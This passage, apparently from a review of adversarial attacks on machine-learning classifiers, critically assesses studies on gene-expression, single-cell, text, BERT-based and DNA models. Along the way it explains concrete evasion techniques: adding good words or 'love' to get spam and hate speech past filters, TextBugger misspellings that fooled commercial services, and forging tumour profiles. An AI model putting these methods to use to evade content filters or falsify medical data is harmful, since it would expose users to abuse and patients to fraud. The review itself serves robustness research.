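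El Ghaoui and Natsoulis also propose a simpler version that minimises the ordinary loss plus $\rho\sum_g \sigma_g|w_g|$, where $\sigma_g$ is the sum of gene $g$'s intervals over all samples. The added term penalises genes with noisy measurements most and sets many weights to exactly zero, so the resulting classifier uses only a few genes and is easier to interpret.

Three related papers study noise and gene selection, so they don't show how often an attacker would succeed. *Robust Sparse Hyperplane Classifiers* (Bhattacharyya, Grate and colleagues, 2004) applies linear classifiers with few non-zero weights to uncertain molecular measurements, for example from normal and tumour tissue. *Symbolic Data Analysis to Defy Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio in Microarray Data* represents microarray readings as intervals to choose genes for breast cancer prognosis, and reports better predictions than an established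 70-gene test. *Iterative feature perturbation method as a gene selector for microarray data* (Canul-Reich, Hall and colleagues) perturbs genes in four cancer datasets to find out which ones a classifier needs.

The results on RNA sequencing are the best evidence available for microarrays. After processing, both technologies give one continuous value per gene, and the same kinds of classifier accept either. An attack that runs on a sequencing classifier should also run on a microarray classifier, but its success rate may be quite different.

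Attacks that rely on extreme outliers could fail if the attacker edits the raw readings. To put all the arrays on a common distribution, the software usually replaces each reading with the typical value for its rank, which reduces an extremely high reading to the typical value for the top rank.

### Turning one tissue into another

The highest success rates come from Targonski, Shealy and colleagues (2019), in *Cellular State Transformations Using Generative Adversarial Networks*. They trained one neural network, the generator, to alter profiles so that another network would misclassify them. Most of their data came from GTEx, a public collection of 11,688 profiles from 53 types of human tissue. They scaled each gene's expression values to between 0 and 1 and used published gene sets containing 36 to 4,386 genes.

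For a profile $x$, the generator outputs a change $G(x)$ of between −1 and 1 for each gene, which is enough to silence any gene or activate it fully. The program adds the change to the profile and cuts off values outside the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the sum of four terms:

- how far the highest score among the other classes exceeds the target's score, much as in Carlini and Wagner's attack
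- how easily a third network, the discriminator, can tell altered profiles from real ones
- the $L_2$ size of the change
- the $L_1$ distance between the altered profile and a random profile drawn from a normal distribution fitted to the target tissue

In six tests, the classifier assigned between 99.8% and 100% of altered profiles to the chosen tissue. With only 36 genes, the generator could make the classifier label every sample in the dataset as tibial nerve, and with 4,386 genes it could do the same for thyroid or the left ventricle of the heart.

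An evasion attack must leave the correct answer unchanged, and it is doubtful that this one does. The last term in the list trains the generator to imitate the target tissue. This worked, as 100 altered profiles were among the target's real profiles on a two-dimensional map.

Targonski and colleagues then took one sample from each of the 53 tissues, turned its expression profile into that of heart tissue, and listed the 20 genes whose expression the generator had raised most. The 53 lists contained only 85 different genes, many of which are involved in muscle contraction or heart disease. The corresponding lists of genes with lowered expression contained 642 different genes, mostly related to the original tissue. The generator had apparently learned to switch off genes typical of the original tissue and switch on those typical of the heart.

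Whether the classifier made a mistake depends on what the label means. If the label records which part of the body the sample came from, editing the file can't change it, and "heart" is wrong. But an attacker could get the same result by pasting a real heart profile into the file, because even a perfect classifier would then output "heart". If the label describes the profile itself, the classifier was right. In both cases, the success rate is poor evidence of a weakness in the classifier.

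Targonski and colleagues say they didn't need the changes to be small, because they wanted biologically meaningful transitions. They still conclude that neural networks for gene expression data are vulnerable to adversarial attacks. They could have tested this by removing the term that makes the profiles resemble the target tissue and strictly limiting the size of the changes. They say this term made the profiles more realistic, but they give no success rates without it.

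They also turned profiles of healthy kidney tissue into each of three kidney cancers. The generator lowered the expression of genes typical of normal kidney, while the genes it raised differed between the cancers. For clear cell carcinoma, the raised genes included some that respond to a lack of oxygen, which is common in tumours. Someone could use such a generator to forge a convincing cancer profile. Preventing this requires protecting the records, because no classifier can recognise a good enough forgery from the profile alone.

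### Gradient attacks on tumour and COVID-19 data

In *FIMBA*, Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi (2024) set a budget for their gradient attacks. Each of their classifiers predicted either whether a sample came from a tumour or whether a lung cell came from a patient with COVID-19.

The tumour data combine The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection of tumour profiles, with a collection of childhood cancers and with healthy tissue from GTEx. They contain 18,673 samples, and filtering reduced the 60,498 genes to the 2,881 most informative. The COVID-19 data cover 2,000 genes in each of 50,000 cells, taken from 19 people who died of the disease and seven others.

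Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi describe both datasets as single-cell data, but TCGA and GTEx measured bulk tissue, so each of those profiles combines many cells. The tumour results therefore apply to whole samples and aren't directly comparable with attacks on single cells. Many of the healthy samples also came from a different project than the tumours, so a classifier could have learned some differences between the projects as well as those between healthy and cancerous tissue.

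Two of the classifiers, a random forest and XGBoost, use decision trees. The random forest combines the predictions of many trees, while in XGBoost each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The other three are neural networks designed for images: a convolutional network (CNN), a ResNet (a deeper convolutional network), and a vision transformer. For these networks, Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi arranged each list of genes in a grid as close to square as possible, such as 40 × 50 for 2,000 genes.

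Genes are neighbours in this grid only because they were close together in a list, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually belong to the same object. A network designed to detect local patterns is therefore an odd choice for such data, and the results may not hold for networks designed for gene expression. FGSM changes each number separately, so it works the same way on the grid as on the list.

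The table gives accuracy after each attack, first for the tumour data and then for the COVID-19 data. Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that adjusts the step size automatically. ZOO estimates the gradient from queries, and the pixel attack searches for a few values to change.

| Classifier | FGSM | Auto-PGD | ZOO | Pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 8.1% / 0.2% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 99.5% / 91.6% | 98.7% / 98.6% |
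| CNN | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0.2% / 0.3% | 99.2% / 78.2% | 99.3% / 90.2% |
| Vision transformer | 18.6% / 0.1% | 12.1% / 32.3% | 99.5% / 88.9% | 99.2% / 96.8% |
| Random forest | no gradient | no gradient | 99.4% / 97.4% | 99.2% / 97.9% |
| XGBoost | no gradient | no gradient | 97.3% / 99.2% | 99.4% / 99.3% |

With two classes, random guessing is right about half the time. An accuracy of 0.1% means that the attack reversed almost every answer, so the gradient reliably gave the harmful direction. This is clear evidence that the first two premises hold for neural networks on gene expression data.

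The budget was very large, however. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi scaled each gene to run from −1 to 1 and set ε to 0.5, so the attack could move every gene by a quarter of its full range. Goodfellow and colleagues used the same relative budget on handwritten digits, but people could see that those digits were still readable. A gene's full range also depends on the most extreme samples in the dataset, and most samples may differ from each other by much less. If a gene's values are base-2 logarithms that run from 0 to 12, a quarter of the range is 3, an eightfold change in messenger RNA. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi didn't test whether a tumour profile altered this much still looks like a tumour, so their results don't show that small changes are enough to fool a classifier.

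The failure of the two black-box attacks is weak evidence of robustness. These attacks hardly changed the data, which remained at least 99.8% similar to the originals by the study's measure. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi had also modified some of the attacks to make them faster. The neural networks that kept 99% accuracy under ZOO collapsed under FGSM, so they had a weakness that a better black-box attack might have found.

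Even the gradient attacks may have been weaker than they could have been. An iterative attack should do at least as well as a single-step attack with the same budget, but the vision transformer's accuracy on the COVID-19 data was 32.3% under the iterative Auto-PGD and 0.1% under the single-step FGSM.

### Steering towards the classifier's own mistakes

Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi also designed an attack of their own that needs no gradient and therefore works on trees. It goes as follows:

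1. Run the classifier on labelled samples and collect those it gets wrong.
2. For the sample to be attacked, find the most similar of these misclassified samples.
3. Rank the genes by SHAP value, a measure of how much each one contributes to the classifier's output.
4. Take the highest-ranked genes and move their values most or all of the way to those of the misclassified sample.

A gene's SHAP value is the average change in the model's output when the gene's value is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing the genes' values. Calculating it exactly is far too slow for thousands of genes, so software estimates it by repeatedly querying the model with some of the values replaced. The ranking of genes was nearly the same for all samples, and Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi found that ten were enough to estimate it.

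Suppose the classifier correctly recognises one tumour but mistakes a similar one for healthy tissue. Copying the values of the important genes from the second profile into the first will tend to make the classifier mistake the first for healthy tissue too. Since both profiles come from real tumours, the mixture is more likely to still look like a tumour than a profile that FGSM has shifted by a quarter of the range. The altered data also resembled the originals in a check based on Fourier transforms.

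A second version of the attack copies genes from correctly classified samples of the opposite class. It worked particularly well against XGBoost, but it has the same problem as the experiment by Targonski and colleagues. If an attacker gradually replaces a tumour profile with a healthy one, "healthy" eventually becomes a reasonable classification.

Altering any single gene had little effect on accuracy. Accuracy fell fastest once the attack had altered roughly 400 genes, although the number differed between the datasets. That is 14% of the genes in the tumour profile and 20% of those in the COVID-19 profile. The attacker also needs query access to the model and labelled data similar to the classifier's, which public datasets may provide.

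### Changing the name of a cell

Fievet and colleagues attacked programs that biologists use to identify cell types. Most of these programs have no gradient, so they can't be attacked with FGSM or PGD, which others had already used on single-cell data for adversarial training. Besides the blood cells, the researchers used three datasets of about 10,000 cells each: breast cancer that had spread to a lymph node, breast cancer that had spread to the liver, and fetal kidneys. Biologists often label a group of similar cells at once, so each attack alters every cell in a group and succeeds if the group's label changes.

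Fievet and colleagues tested three published classifiers and built two more, a random forest (scRF) and a neural network (scMLP). The table shows how many single-gene attacks they found on nine types of blood cell. The "normal range" column covers attacks that set a gene to the 1st or 99th percentile of its values, and the "outlier" column covers attacks that set it to more than a hundred times the largest value in the dataset, in either direction. The last column shows how many genes a stronger attack, using an estimated gradient, had to change to relabel one group of monocytes (a type of white blood cell).

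| Classifier | How it decides | Single-gene attacks, normal range | Single-gene attacks, outlier | Genes changed, estimated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scType | Scores known marker genes | 185 | over 1,500 | 4 |
| CHETAH | Works through a hierarchy of cell types | 2 | 4 | not tested |
| scAnnotatR | One support vector machine per cell type, on selected genes | 6 | 80 | 9 |
| scRF | 500 decision trees | 0 | 0 | 290 |
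| scMLP | Neural network | 0 | about 200,000 | 296 |

Testing all 20,000 or so genes one at a time would take about 55 hours at ten seconds per test, so the program splits them into 100 batches and alters all the genes in a batch at once. If this changes the label, the program halves the batch and tests each half, repeating until it isolates one gene. When only one gene can change the label, the search takes just over 100 tests. It can miss a gene if other genes in the batch cancel its effect, so a zero in the table doesn't quite prove that no such gene exists.

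The way scType scores cells suggests why switching on ICAM1 made it label naive B cells as endothelial cells. For each cell type, the program has one list of genes that should be active and another of genes that should be silent, and it calculates a score from both. If ICAM1 is on the active list for endothelial cells, raising its expression to the top of its range in every cell directly increases the endothelial score. A person who knew the other B-cell markers would probably treat one unexpected gene as an anomaly, but scType only compares total scores. When Fievet and colleagues ran scType on the complete blood dataset, switching on a gene changed a group's label in about 12 cases per group on average, while switching one off did so in only one. Neither change altered the label for platelets.

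Some of these attacks may have changed the correct answer. The package's documentation on Bioconductor, a repository of software for biology, says a single-gene attack is a problem when the gene has no known role in the difference between the cell types. Some of the examples are weak by that standard. Switching off RPS27 made scAnnotatR label naive CD4 T cells as memory CD4 T cells, but the gene's activity differs between the two. A better example is a change to CAMKK2 that made the neural network label CD8 T cells as monocytes, although the gene's activity doesn't differ significantly between these types.

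The package also includes a "max-change" attack, which searches for the largest set of genes it can alter without changing the label. This tests for the opposite failure, where the label stays the same when it should change. In the lymph node data, the attack could push all but 4,506 of about 25,000 genes to an extreme of their normal range, a change obvious on a heatmap, while the random forest still gave the same label.

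### An estimated gradient with large steps

The attack in the last column of the table works on one gene at a time. The program raises the gene by a set amount in every cell and queries the classifier. It then checks whether the most likely cell type has lost ground to the second most likely. If raising the gene helps, the program keeps the increase, and if it hurts, the program lowers the gene instead. It moves on to the next gene until the second cell type takes the lead. Each change has the form

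$$x'_j = x_j + s\,(\alpha|x_j| + \varepsilon)$$

where $s$ is +1 or −1 and α and ε set the size of the step. This is like FGSM applied to one gene at a time, except that genes with larger values can move further. The program begins with the genes that best distinguish the cell types, and it skips any that have no effect.

The number of genes the attack must change depends on the step size. With α and ε both at 0.5, the attack on the neural network had to change 1,297 genes on average over four groups of cells, one from each dataset. With both at 10, it had to change 42 and took seven minutes instead of three hours. In a linear model, an attack with steps 20 times as large should have to change about a twentieth as many genes. Here the number fell by a factor of 31, perhaps because the attack starts with the most informative genes.

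Some of the new labels would matter in a clinic. With the smaller steps, changes to 28 genes made scAnnotatR classify a group of 205 macrophages (immune cells) from the liver data as malignant.

### Why trees and neural networks fail differently

The random forest resisted all attacks that changed one gene, even to an outlier value, while most outlier attacks fooled the neural network. The blood dataset has about 13,700 genes, so with nine cell types and two directions of change, there are around 247,000 possible outlier attacks. About 200,000 of them, or roughly four in five, worked against the neural network.

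A neural network multiplies each input by a weight. If a gene has a weight of 0.001, an ordinary change of 3 adds 0.003 to a unit in the next layer, which hardly matters. A change of 30,000 adds 30, which can outweigh all the other genes combined. In a decision tree, a value of 30,000 has the same effect as one that only just passes the threshold. Each of the forest's 500 trees also uses only some of the genes, so a single gene can change only a few votes. Fievet and colleagues give the same explanation for CHETAH's resistance, but it fits CHETAH less well because its tree is a hierarchy of cell types rather than a series of thresholds on single genes.

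The neural network's weakness is easy to fix, since a laboratory can reject or clip values outside the normal range before classification. Without outliers, the neural network did as well as the forest against single-gene attacks, and the estimated-gradient attack had to change almost the same number of genes for both models.

That attack works on a forest, even though trees have zero slope, because the program takes steps large enough to carry some cells past a threshold. This changes some of the votes, and the program uses those changes to find which direction helps. The attack stops as soon as another cell type scores highest, so the wrong type led by only a small margin. When Fievet and colleagues let it continue through 4,000 genes with α and ε at 10, the forest's scores still separated the cell types almost as well as before. For scAnnotatR, 500 genes and steps a tenth as large were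 enough to reduce performance substantially.

Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi attacked classifiers of tumour and COVID-19 data by copying the values of the most important genes from misclassified samples. The accuracy of the neural networks kept falling as they altered more genes. For the tree-based models, it levelled off after 500 to 600 genes on the tumour data and 800 to 1,250 on the COVID-19 data. One plausible reason is that the remaining genes had little effect on the trees' decisions. The trees did much worse when the attack set randomly chosen genes to random values anywhere in the range, probably because this pushes many genes past the trees' thresholds at once. But such random profiles look nothing like real ones, so they are easy to detect.

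The number of genes a classifier uses seems to matter as much to its robustness as whether it is a tree or a network. scType and scAnnotatR rely on selected genes, and the estimated-gradient attack defeated them by changing four and nine genes respectively. The forest and the neural network use nearly all genes, so the attack had to change almost 300. This complicates the case for the sparse classifiers that El Ghaoui and Natsoulis proposed for microarrays. Using few genes limits the damage from a small shift in every gene, but it also gives each gene more influence, which helps an attacker who can change a few genes a lot.

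None of these experiments tests a single-cell foundation model, a large network that developers train on profiles of very many cells and then fine-tune for tasks such as identifying cell types. A laboratory that fine-tunes a public cell model could face the kind of transfer attack that Nafez and colleagues ran on fine-tuned speech recognisers.

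## Attacks on documents and words represented as vectors

An attacker can upload an altered recording or edit a file of gene activity, but can't give a spam filter an altered document vector, because the filter receives words and computes the vector itself. The attacker can still work out an altered vector and then look for words that match it, or edit the words directly and use the vector only as a guide. Editing the words directly has worked much better.

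### A spam filter that uses LSI

Suppose a spam filter counts only the words "loan", "prize", "meeting" and "report". LSI reduces these four counts to two dimensions, with the axes (0.707, 0.707, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.707, 0.707). The first coordinate grows with every "loan" or "prize" and the second with every "meeting" or "report". The filter classifies a message as spam if the first coordinate exceeds the second. A message that contains "loan" twice and "prize" once has the counts (2, 1, 0, 0) and the LSI vector (2.12, 0), so the filter blocks it.

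The shortest path to the boundary lowers the first coordinate by 1.06 and raises the second by 1.06. The smallest change to the word counts that does this gives (1.25, 0.25, 0.75, 0.75), but word counts must be whole numbers. Rounding gives (1, 0, 1, 1), which gets past the filter, but the message loses one mention of the loan and its only mention of the prize.

A spammer who wants to keep the whole offer can add office words instead. Three make the two coordinates equal, and a fourth makes the second larger. For example, adding "meeting" twice and "report" twice gives the counts (2, 1, 2, 2) and the vector (2.12, 2.83). This change has an $L_2$ size of 2.83 in the counts, almost twice the 1.5 of the shortest attack. Lowd and Meek studied this "good-word attack" in 2005.

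Good-word attacks carry over to LSI directly if the classifier is linear. Suppose it multiplies the LSI vector $z = U_k^\top d$ by weights $a$. The score is then

$$a^\top z = a^\top U_k^\top d = (U_k a)^\top d$$

which is a weighted sum of the word counts $d$, with weights $U_k a$. In the example, $a$ is (1, −1), and the four words have weights of 0.707, 0.707, −0.707 and −0.707. The filter is therefore an ordinary linear spam filter with some restrictions on its weights, much like the filters in the earliest research on evasion.

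An attacker who knows the model can calculate $U_k a$ and pick the words with the most negative weights. One who sees only the score can add a word and query the filter again to see how the score changes. If the classifier is a neural network, the words have no fixed weights, but multiplying the network's gradient by $U_k$ shows how the score would change with each word's count. The attacker can add the word that should lower the score most, recalculate and repeat.

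LSI gives similar weights to words that occur in the same documents, which makes swapping one such word for another less useful to an attacker. In the example, replacing "loan" with "prize" leaves the vector unchanged. But the same grouping helps an attacker who adds words, because many words from office correspondence will lower the score.

The number of added words needed to evade a real LSI filter depends on the filter's weights and the message's distance from the boundary. Experiments on other text classifiers suggest that a few dozen can seriously degrade performance. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) appended 10 to 50 harmless words to hateful messages and tested them on seven published hate-speech detectors, none of which used LSI. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of hateful messages a detector catches with the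 share of its alarms that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector.

One detector was an LSTM, a neural network that reads a text word by word. Its F1 score fell from 0.70 to 0.27 when the added words came from a list of the 1,000 most common English words, which an attacker can use without knowing anything about the detector. It fell to 0.15 when they came from the harmless messages in the training data. The scores of two detectors that counted short runs of characters fell from 0.75 to between 0.47 and 0.50. The score of a third type barely changed, from 0.50 to 0.48 or 0.45. This type had to distinguish hateful, merely offensive and harmless messages. Most of its training examples were offensive, and adding pleasant words does little to make a hateful message look merely offensive.

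Hate speech suits this attack because an insult is still an insult after the attacker appends fifty pleasant words, even though appending an insult to a pleasant message would make it insulting. The third premise therefore holds however many words the attacker adds, as long as readers can tell where the original message ends.

In a shorter version of the attack, Gröndahl and colleagues removed all the spaces from a message and added the word "love". A detector that looks up whole words then has only one long unknown word and one friendly word to classify. The F1 scores of all five word-based detectors fell to 0.01 or less, while the character-based detectors still scored 0.52 and 0.55. Readers can recover the original message with some effort, but a filter could easily flag a message that has almost no spaces.

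### Why the nearest word can undo an attack

Word embeddings pose a different problem, because every word has a fixed vector. For example, a classifier might use two-dimensional embeddings in which "good" is (1.0, 0.2), "fine" is (0.8, 0.1) and "bad" is (0.9, −0.6). If it labels a one-word review positive when the second value exceeds 0.15, it classifies "good" and "bad" correctly but mislabels "fine" as negative.

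An attacker moves the vector for "good" to (0.95, 0.10), which makes the classifier label the review "negative". To turn this vector back into text, the attacker looks for the nearest word. That word is still "good", at a distance of 0.11, compared with 0.15 for "fine" and 0.70 for "bad". The review therefore doesn't change, and the classifier gives it the original label.

A larger step produces a real adversarial example only if it is between 0.25 and about 0.43. The classifier uses only the second value, so a gradient attack lowers only that one. Lowering it by 0.05 is enough to change the class, but "fine" doesn't become the nearest word until the attacker has lowered it by 0.25, five times as far. Beyond about 0.43, the nearest word is "bad", which changes the review's meaning and makes "negative" the correct answer. An attacker who ignored the gradient and tried the other two words would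 have found "fine" in two queries.

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, which makes the mismatch worse. Small changes to many coordinates add up, so an attack can change the class while staying very close to the original word. The smaller the successful perturbation, the more likely rounding is to remove it. An attack that looks strong in the vector space may therefore have no effect on text.

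### Using the gradient to choose words

The first attempts to get around this problem date from 2016. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, attacked an LSTM that classified film reviews as positive or negative, using a dictionary of 10,000 words and embeddings with 128 coordinates. Their attack goes as follows:

1. Select a word in the review.
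2. Compute the gradient of the current class's score with respect to that word's vector, and keep only the signs.
3. Find the dictionary word that differs from the selected word in the direction closest to those signs.
4. Make the replacement, and move on to another word if the class hasn't changed.

The method uses gradient signs, as FGSM does, but does not limit the size of the change, since the new word can be any distance from the original. It changed the class of all 2,000 training reviews by replacing an average of 9.18 words out of about 71. The network had fitted these reviews perfectly but was only 78% accurate on new ones, so it was not a strong target.

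The procedure has no step that preserves a review's meaning or grammar. It changed the opening of one review from "I wouldn't rent this one" to "Excellent wouldn't rent this one". A reader can still tell that the reviewer disliked the film, but the procedure could also replace "terrible" with "excellent" and reverse the opinion. Papernot and colleagues left the grammar to future work.

In the same year, Miyato and colleagues left their small perturbations as vectors, since their aim was better training. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) adapts their method to allow changes only in the directions of other words, which makes it easier to recover a text. The researchers find the word with the largest perturbation in a sentence and replace it with the word the perturbation points towards. In one example, changing "this" to "that" turned a negative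 prediction into a positive one without altering the meaning. They say that the method of Miyato and colleagues hardly ever yields such texts.

Gong and colleagues also searched for perturbations in the embedding space. According to *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019), a survey, they judged the results by Word Mover's Distance, which measures how far the words of one text must move in the embedding space to become the words of another. The survey finds their altered texts less readable than those made with the restricted directions. Word Mover's Distance is calculated from embeddings, so it also has their faults, such as placing "good" and "bad" close together.

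### Rounding compared with direct edits

In *TextBugger*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) measured the success rates of two baseline attacks that alter word embeddings and then replace the altered vectors with their nearest words. One baseline alters the embeddings with FGSM, and the other uses DeepFool, which moves an input step by step towards the closest decision boundary. They tested both on three classifiers of film reviews: logistic regression, a convolutional network (CNN) and an LSTM.

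The TextBugger attack uses the gradient only to rank words by their influence on the classifier. It then tries five edits on the most influential word: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with a similar-looking character, and replacing the whole word with one of its five nearest neighbours. It keeps the edit that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next word. The attack fails if the new text's meaning, as measured by a separate sentence-similarity model, differs too much from the original's.

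The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. The short reviews have 32 words on average and the long ones 216.

| Classifier | Reviews | FGSM, then nearest word | DeepFool, then nearest word | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Short | 32.4% | 35.2% | 92.7% |
| Logistic regression | Long | 41.1% | 30.0% | 95.2% |
| CNN | Short | 25.7% | 28.5% | 85.1% |
| CNN | Long | 36.2% | 23.9% | 90.5% |
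| LSTM | Short | 25.0% | 24.4% | 80.2% |
| LSTM | Long | 31.5% | 26.3% | 86.7% |

TextBugger succeeded two to four times as often as the baselines, even though it changed about as much of the text as the FGSM baseline (both altered between 4% and 11% of the words). Changing a random 10% of the words succeeded less than 3% of the time, so gradients still provide useful information after rounding. DeepFool did worse than FGSM in four of the six tests. It looks for a change that only just crosses the decision boundary, and rounding is especially likely to undo such a change.

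The comparison somewhat exaggerates the advantage of direct edits. TextBugger can misspell words, while the baselines have to choose words from the dictionary. A misspelling such as "fo0lish" works well against these classifiers because they replace every word they don't know with the same "unknown" vector. This in effect deletes the word for the classifier, while people can still read it. FGSM is also a single-step attack, and a method that took many steps and checked the nearest words along the way would probably have done better.

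Misspellings are effective because changing one letter of a word in an ordinary word2vec model produces a very different vector or puts the word outside the vocabulary. *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation* (Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues, 2022) introduces a variant that computes each vector from the word's spelling as well as its context. Among 100 dictionary words, the correlation between differences in spelling and distances between vectors was 0.77 for this variant, compared with 0.05 for a widely used method based on fragments of words. With the variant, a small change to the text therefore tends to produce only a small change in the vector, as it does for images and sound.

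TextBugger also works without the gradient. The attacker removes each word in turn, notes how much the classifier's confidence drops, and edits the words whose removal lowers it most. Li and colleagues tried this on ten commercial or public systems for sentiment analysis. On the long reviews, it succeeded every time against services from Microsoft and Amazon, 70.1% of the time against Google's, and 65.7% against the most resistant system. Fooling Amazon's service required changing only 1.2% of the words, which is two or three per review. The companies said they would fix the problem in their next versions, so these rates apply to the services as they were in 2018.

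In a user study, people correctly recognised 94.9% of the altered texts, so most attacks left the correct answer unchanged. The study is stronger evidence for the third premise than the automatic similarity check. Li and colleagues found that word2vec could list "better" as the nearest neighbour of "worst", and switched to GloVe vectors to avoid such replacements. But GloVe also learns from context, so it may have the same fault.

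### Synonyms and the number of dimensions

Attacks can succeed without misspellings. In *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers*, Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay (2024) used an attack based on TextFooler, which replaces influential words with synonyms. TextFooler finds the synonyms using word vectors adjusted to separate words with opposite meanings, and checks that the whole text keeps a similar meaning. They attacked ten LSTMs with word2vec embeddings of between 100 and 1,100 dimensions. The models classified 91% to 95% of unaltered film reviews correctly, but only 22% to 33% after attacks tailored to each model.

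The longer embeddings were no easier to attack. Accuracy under attack was 26% with 100 dimensions and 28% with 1,100, with no clear trend in between. The theories that link vulnerability to dimension assume that an attacker can change every coordinate a little. A synonym attack replaces only a few whole vectors, so its options depend on how many words the text contains and how many acceptable synonyms each one has, not on the length of the embeddings.

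Chattopadhyay and colleagues instead infer that an attack works well only on a model with the same embedding dimension. When they gave each model the texts made to attack the other nine, accuracy was between 68% and 86%. They propose combining models with different dimensions as a defence.

Their results don't support that explanation very well. If dimension were the cause, attacks should transfer better between models with nearly equal dimensions. But the average accuracy on attacks made for another model was about 77% both when the two models' dimensions differed by only 50 and when one model had 100 dimensions and the other had 900 or more. A simpler explanation is that each attack fits the particular network it was made for. The attack stops as soon as that network's prediction changes, which leaves the text just across that network's decision boundary, and another network's boundary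 will usually lie somewhere else. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have to test the attacks on a second network trained with the same dimension, but their tables include no such comparison.

Attacks made against one model still lowered the accuracy of another by about 16 percentage points on average, so they transferred weakly between these models. An attacker who wanted better transfer could keep replacing words after the first model had changed its answer, but this would alter the text more.

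The same attack was much less effective on short Twitter messages, where it reduced accuracy from around 80% to between 56% and 67%. Tweets have fewer words to replace, and each replacement changes the overall meaning more, so fewer candidates pass the similarity check.

### One vector added to every word

Attacks that alter vectors without converting them back to text can look far more impressive. Gao and Oates (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification*, searched for a single vector that would fool a classifier when added to the embedding of every token in every text. The classifiers were versions of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers computed the vector in much the same way as the universal perturbations for speech, with a limit on its $L_2$ norm.

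With a budget of 0.2, the vector reduced accuracy on film reviews from 92.9% to 58.5%. When the task was to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, accuracy fell from 91.8% to 49.9%, no better than random guessing. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect, as with images and speech. Ten per cent of the training data was enough to find an effective vector.

Gao and Oates also allowed a different vector for each token in the vocabulary, and this did less damage than the single shared vector. An attacker with separate vectors could always make them all equal, so the difference can't be a property of the classifier, and the results understate what a separate-vector attack can do. The difference probably comes from the search, because every training text helps to improve a shared vector, while a vector for a rare word improves only when that word appears.

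People can't see or hear a change to an embedding, so the researchers tested whether it was small by comparing each token's five nearest neighbours before and after the change. With the film-review classifier and a budget of 0.2, about 84% of the neighbours stayed the same, so the perturbation hardly disturbed the relations between words. This also suggests that rounding each vector to the nearest word would often undo the perturbation, since a vector that keeps its neighbours has probably not moved far from its own word.

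To produce texts, Gao and Oates found the closest neighbour of each token after the perturbation, then replaced the one token whose new neighbour was furthest away. They print five successful examples and give no success rate. The examples come from a task of classifying sentences as acceptable or unacceptable English, so a replacement can easily change the right answer. One attack turned "the bears sniffed" into "a bears sniffed", and the classifier correctly changed its label from acceptable to unacceptable. Another replaced the full stop after "terry delighted" with a semicolon, and the classifier wrongly labelled the fragment acceptable.

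The attack on the embeddings would be a practical threat if a man-in-the-middle could alter them directly. For attackers who can only submit text, the fall to 58.5% measures the network's sensitivity but does not estimate the risk.

### Decoding an altered vector into a new text

A generative model can also turn a vector back into a document. In *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations*, Sooksatra, Khanal and Rivas (2024) trained an encoder that turns a whole news story into a vector and a decoder that generates a story from a vector. They applied FGSM to the vector with ε = 0.05, then decoded the perturbed vector into text. The decoder always outputs real words, so the attacker doesn't have to search for the nearest ones.

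The target classifier sorted stories into World, Sport, Business and Sci/Tech with 90% accuracy. The attack succeeded on 15% of World stories, 28% of Sport, 25% of Business and 33% of Sci/Tech, counting a move to any wrong class as a success. Most of the successful attacks on Sport stories moved them to World.

These rates are modest, and they are hard to interpret because the decoder didn't reproduce stories faithfully even before the attack. It turned a report about American cyclists who had won Olympic medals into one about India's cricket board, and a report about a massacre of Congolese refugees in Burundi into one about Israeli troops in Gaza. Sooksatra and colleagues accept such reconstructions because the topic stays the same, but a spammer or a journalist with a particular message to get across could not use them.

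An attack counted as successful if the classifier gave the decoded story its original topic before the perturbation and a different one afterwards. No human labelled the altered stories. In one example, changing a few words at the end of a story about Google's profits moved it from Business to Sci/Tech. A reader could reasonably file a story about Google under either topic, so the classifier may not have made a mistake. The decoder can preserve an attack that rounding to the nearest word would usually undo, but it doesn't preserve the document as rounding usually does.

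### Fixed edits on a newer classifier

Simple edits don't always fool a text classifier. In 2026, Hummel and colleagues tested a spam filter for text messages. The filter was based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and classified 98.75% of messages correctly. They took a few spam messages, replaced some letters with digits, as in "netw0rk", inserted extra spaces, and added a polite phrase such as "Thanks for your time." The filter still classified every one of them as spam, and in most cases its confidence changed only slightly.

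DistilBERT has one advantage over the older word-based classifiers, which is that it splits an unfamiliar word into smaller pieces in its vocabulary, so a misspelling doesn't simply disappear. But the edits were also much weaker than a real attack. Hummel and colleagues chose them in advance, without using the filter's responses, and the polite phrase was far shorter than the 10 to 50 words that Gröndahl and colleagues appended. Their result agrees with the tests by Li and colleagues, in which random changes also failed, but it gives little indication of how well the filter would resist an attacker who kept trying different words.

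BERT and DistilBERT are also very small by the standards of 2026. Larger language models make better use of context and may be less affected by misspellings and irrelevant additions. But this is robustness to ordinary noise, and Whisper's results on speech suggest that it may not extend to optimised attacks.

### DNA and protein sequences

Models of biological sequences have the same problem as models of text, because DNA has four letters and proteins are chains of 20 kinds of amino acid. Like language models, these models turn each letter or group of letters into an embedding.

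In *GenoArmory*, Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2025) attacked five DNA models on 26 classification tasks, such as recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene. They define the success rate as the relative loss of accuracy, so a fall from 90% to 45% counts as 50%. Two attacks from research on text did best. BertAttack, which uses a language model to suggest replacements that fit the context, averaged 99.0%, and TextFooler averaged 94.7%. PGD averaged 39.1%, and Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi's method, designed for gene expression, averaged 37.1%.

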